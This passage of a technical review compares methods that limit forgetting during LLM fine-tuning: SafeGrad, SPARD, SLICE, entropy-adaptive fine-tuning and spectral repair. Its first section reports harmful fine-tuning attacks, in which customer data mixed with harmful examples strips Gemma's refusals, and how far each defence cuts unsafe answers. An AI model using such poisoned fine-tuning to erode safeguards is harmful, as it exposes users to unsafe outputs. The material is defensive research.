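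The divergence and its gradient are zero before training starts, so SafeGrad does not protect the first step. After that step, a conflict appears if the customer's data moved the model's outputs on the trusted requests, even if the data are harmless. A conflict under this loss is therefore not evidence of an attack. The loss also preserves any unsafe answers that the original model gave to the trusted requests.

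*SPARD* (2026) describes a method that takes the customer's step and then measures the safety loss at the new parameters. If the loss is above a threshold, the method uses a first-order approximation to project the parameters back towards the safe region. Measuring the loss after the step can reveal damage from curvature that gradients computed before the step would miss.

### Results as the share of harmful data grows

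Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly from a task that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They replaced 5% to 25% of the examples with harmful requests and answers, and gave 100 trusted examples to the defences that need them. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test requests that drew an answer another model judged unsafe. SafeInstr mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data. PTST leaves out the safety instructions during fine-tuning and restores them when the model is in use.

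| Share of harmful data | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | PTST | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 19.7 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's accuracy on the film reviews averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for plain fine-tuning. It also kept unsafe answers rare with Llama 3 8B (2.9% on average) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%).

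The projection may not account for most of this protection, because it removes only a small component of the customer's gradient. The average cosine between the customer's gradient and the alignment gradient was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. By the 1 − cos² rule, projection at a cosine of −0.05 removes only 0.25% of the customer's progress, which helps explain why accuracy hardly falls.

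The other changes could matter more than projection. When 20% of the data was harmful, SafeInstr gave unsafe answers 32.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for SafeGrad with the refusal loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the divergence. The first drop combines the effects of projection and of using a full batch of trusted examples at every step, instead of about one trusted example in eleven. The second comes from changing the loss. The main ablations vary the loss, ρ and the number of trusted examples, but they don't test the divergence without projection, which would show whether the other changes matter more.

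The test also favours SafeGrad because the harmful training examples, the trusted examples and the test requests all come from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. An attacker might use harmful requests unlike the trusted examples. This mismatch may matter less than it seems, because *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients on different refusal examples lie close to the same few directions, so one general example can nearly replace a whole batch. This would also explain why ten trusted examples were enough.

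Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, doubt that protecting selected parts of a model is enough, because information about safety is spread over many weights. Attacks on a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B succeeded 53.8% of the time, and 18.4% of the time when half of the weights had been frozen. Their method re-expresses each weight matrix in directions taken from the layer's inputs on safety examples, then freezes the coefficients that matter most. With 10% of the coefficients frozen, the attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time.

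The objection applies only partly to SafeGrad, which Kim and colleagues did not test. A gradient is a direction across all the trainable weights, so projecting along it doesn't require safety to be confined to a few of them. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most safety-relevant ordinary weights cut the success rate of attacks from 20.8% to 9.2%, and changing the directions lowered it further to 6.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from careful selection.

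### SLICE's single projection

Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, project only once, before training on each new task. Their method, SLICE, chooses the starting values for LoRA. The added weights are the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so a frozen matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + BA

Normally A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. SLICE first averages the gradient over at most eight batches from the new task, and does the same for samples from all the earlier tasks. If these average gradients, G_new and G_old, conflict, SLICE removes a fraction c of G_new's component along G_old to get G̃. Setting c = 1 gives A-GEM's full projection.

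SLICE then applies singular value decomposition to each layer's part of G̃. For adapters of rank r, the columns of B are the r leading output directions, but the rows of A are the input directions ranked r + 1 to 2r. Pasquali and colleagues took this pairing from LoRA-GA, an earlier method that does the same without projection, and acknowledge that nobody has fully explained why it works. Finally, SLICE rescales A and B and subtracts their product from the frozen weights, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. Training itself uses neither projection nor replay.

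SLICE was tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with six sequences of five or six tasks. Three of these, called Opposite 1 to 3 here, were built by searching 1.37 million combinations of five tasks for those whose gradients conflicted most. The table gives results at c = 1 and rank 64. Forgetting is the average drop in points between learning a task and the end of the sequence, so a negative value means later training helped.

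| Sequence | Forgetting, standard LoRA | Forgetting, LoRA-GA | Forgetting, SLICE | Final score, standard LoRA | Final score, LoRA-GA | Final score, SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| G2 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| TRACE | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.8 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Opposite 1 | 14.7 | 5.1 | −4.0 | 12.5 | 17.6 | 29.5 |
| Opposite 2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 25.1 | 16.5 | 14.2 |
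| Opposite 3 | 22.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 16.6 |

SLICE forgot less than standard LoRA on four sequences and more on two, although Pasquali and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. On G2, its higher final score came mostly from learning the tasks better initially. The comparison with LoRA-GA is more useful because it isolates the effect of the projection. SLICE forgot more than LoRA-GA on four of the six sequences. With at most 64 test examples per task, differences of one or two points could be noise, but the nine-point improvement on Opposite 1 probably is not.

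The size of the adapter's contribution mattered as much as its direction. On Opposite 3, halving the factor that scales BA reduced SLICE's forgetting from 12.8 points to −0.9 in a run with c = 0.5. This reduction is about as large as SLICE's advantage over standard LoRA on the same sequence, and standard LoRA started at a different scale.

Opposite 2 also suggests that gradient conflict is an unreliable predictor of damage. The search selected it for strongly opposed gradients, yet standard LoRA lost only 1.4 points to forgetting there, compared with 9.8 on G2, which was not selected for conflict.

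### How long a one-time projection can protect

SLICE's projection doesn't guarantee that even the first training step will be free of conflict. It determines where A and B start, but training then uses the ordinary gradient G. For a small step of plain gradient descent, ignoring the scale of A and B, the change in W is proportional to

−(G AᵀA + B Bᵀ G)

Suppose G has rows (−3, 0) and (0, 4), and the gradient on the earlier tasks has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Projection replaces the −3 with zero. At rank 1, SLICE's rule then gives B the second output direction and A the first input direction. The first term of the formula brings back the −3 and the second supplies the 4, so the step includes the entire conflict. LoRA-GA would choose the same A and B without projection. Starting both matrices from the leading directions would avoid the conflict in this example.

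Real adapters have far more directions, so the projection may still move them in a useful one. But SLICE computes one projection coefficient for the whole model and then decomposes and rescales each layer separately. This can bring back a conflict in one layer that agreement in another had offset.

Any protection at the start of training also has to last until the end. Su and Zhang made small changes to a model's parameters and measured how its margins on protected facts responded later in the run. With plain gradient descent, the response stayed proportional to the size of the change for the full run, usually 40 steps, but with Adam it stayed proportional for only about ten. SLICE's experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for three passes over each task. At their batch size, three passes over 1,000 examples would take about 94 steps, so a first-order argument about the start of training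 can't explain protection at the end.

The initial gradients may also point to the wrong layers. Across 14 subjects, Wang and colleagues found the most negative gradient cosines mainly in the query and key matrices, which determine where a model attends. The accumulated updates for different subjects were mismatched mainly in other matrices, and the overall mismatch tracked forgetting more closely than gradient conflict did. As with Gradient Rewiring, repeating the projection during training would require keeping access to the earlier data.

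### Confident conflicts

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the source of the damage in the new data, at "confident conflicts", which are tokens where the model is confident but the training label differs from its prediction. In one of their examples, the model strongly expects "ball" but the label is "truncated icosahedron". Their method has no retained gradient to project against.

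A low probability for the label isn't enough to identify such a token, because the model may simply be unsure. Entropy separates the two cases. It is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

summed over the possible next tokens v, and it is low when nearly all the probability is on one of them. The method multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, computed over the 20 most probable tokens and divided by ln 20 so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. If a model gives a wrong token 98% and the label 2%, the weight is about 0.03. If it gives five tokens 20% each, the weight is 0.54.

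Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce. But the gradient at the logits is only about 1.5 times as large in the 98% case as in the five-way tie. How far the logits have to move probably matters more. A tiny step can break the tie in favour of the label, while the 98% case requires closing a gap of 3.9 between two logits.

The main evidence comes from removing these tokens from the loss. Ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability nearly eliminated forgetting in the tests. Training on those tokens therefore contributes to the damage, but dropping the hardest labels also reduces how far the weights move. A comparison with DFT, which weights tokens by probability alone, gives better support for using entropy. DFT caused more forgetting than the entropy method on all three models in the main experiment and produced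 smaller gains in mathematics.

That experiment trained the models on 19,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent on three mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Model | Mathematics: before | Plain fine-tuning | Entropy-adaptive | General: before | Plain fine-tuning | Entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
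| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter model provides the strongest result because it had much room to improve. The entropy method kept nearly all of the model's 22.7-point gain in mathematics and cut its loss in general performance from 3.2 points to 1.1. The smallest model gained only about one point in mathematics with either method, so its results are weak evidence on whether a model can learn as much with the entropy method as with plain fine-tuning. On GLM4-9B, almost two-thirds of the forgetting remained with the entropy method.

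### Whether confident errors stay in place

The entropy weight is the same for a confident error as for equally confident knowledge, even though a correction has to change the error. In the training curves, plain fine-tuning drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, while under the entropy method it stayed roughly level. The method therefore preserves old behaviour partly by not learning the labels that contradict it.

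This doesn't necessarily hurt mathematics scores, because many of the contradictions may concern wording, and a model can solve a problem without adopting its teacher's phrasing. But some of the low-entropy tokens evidently matter. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B scored 65.6% in mathematics after training, down from 68.3% before.

The entropy method's developers acknowledge that it is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and can protect a model's confident mistakes. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about training objectives in general. Objectives that favour the model's existing predictions work better where its prior knowledge is strong, while those that push against these predictions work better where that knowledge is weak. Mathematics is therefore a favourable test for the entropy method, since models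 see a lot of it in pretraining.

For a single corrected token, the method would delay the correction without making it safer. If training treats the token's weight as a constant, the weight only shortens the gradient, as λ does in Gradient Rewiring, and Adam would largely cancel this effect. As the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 50%, the weight grows from 0.03 to 0.23, so the correction speeds up. If an engineer kept training until the answer changed, the model's parameters would follow much the same path as in plain fine-tuning, with much the same damage. In a large dataset, the token weights do change the direction of the update, because they give relatively more influence to tokens the model is unsure about. When training stops after a fixed number of passes, confident errors are the most likely to remain.

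Some of the forgetting from contradictory labels may also be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented biographies, then on new ones that reused only some of the old answers. Recall of old facts with the other answers collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, then slowly declined. They trace the collapse to a shift that moved the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which blocked recall without erasing the facts. In a simplified model, this shift grew while the model was confidently wrong about the new facts and shrank once it had learned them.

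If this also happens in larger models, a test midway through training would overstate the loss of knowledge. Weakening the updates on confident conflicts might keep the shift small but could also delay the learning that reverses it. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained model by removing one direction from each weight update, so protecting a single direction can preserve much of the old knowledge when the damage is shared across facts. It would do little to prevent the later decline, which came from separate changes to individual facts.

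### Retained data and cost

| Method | What represents the old behaviour | When the method uses it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Trusted requests and the original model's outputs on them | Every step | 3.8 times the GPU memory-hours of plain fine-tuning |
| SLICE | Samples from all earlier tasks | Once before each new task | A few batches of gradients and one decomposition per matrix |
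| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | The model's confidence on the new data | Every token | Almost none |

SafeGrad's retained data cover only refusals, so it doesn't directly protect knowledge of history or the ability to write code. Much of its computation goes to running the original model alongside the new one. The refusal loss doesn't need the original model, and using it reduces the computation to about twice that of plain fine-tuning. The experiments used LoRA, so an engineer might also save memory by switching off the added weights to get the original model's outputs.

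SLICE discards its sample of old data after computing the starting values, but it needs a fresh sample before the next task, so someone has to keep the earlier data for as long as new tasks are expected. This removes much of the privacy benefit. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning stores no old data, but it can't check abilities that the new data don't exercise, and it protects them only by making the overall update gentler.

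A developer can also try to repair the damage after fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) examined 14 fine-tuned models and found that 13 had a severe drop on at least one test unrelated to their new task. Its repair method, which uses no data, decomposes the total change in each weight matrix and deletes the weaker components, on the theory that these are mostly noise from training. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.9 times the median singular value. On average, the method recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task.

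The same repair would probably have no effect on a single correction made by plain gradient descent. A few steps on one short example change a large matrix along only a few directions, so most of the singular values of the change are zero. Their median is then also zero, so the method deletes nothing.
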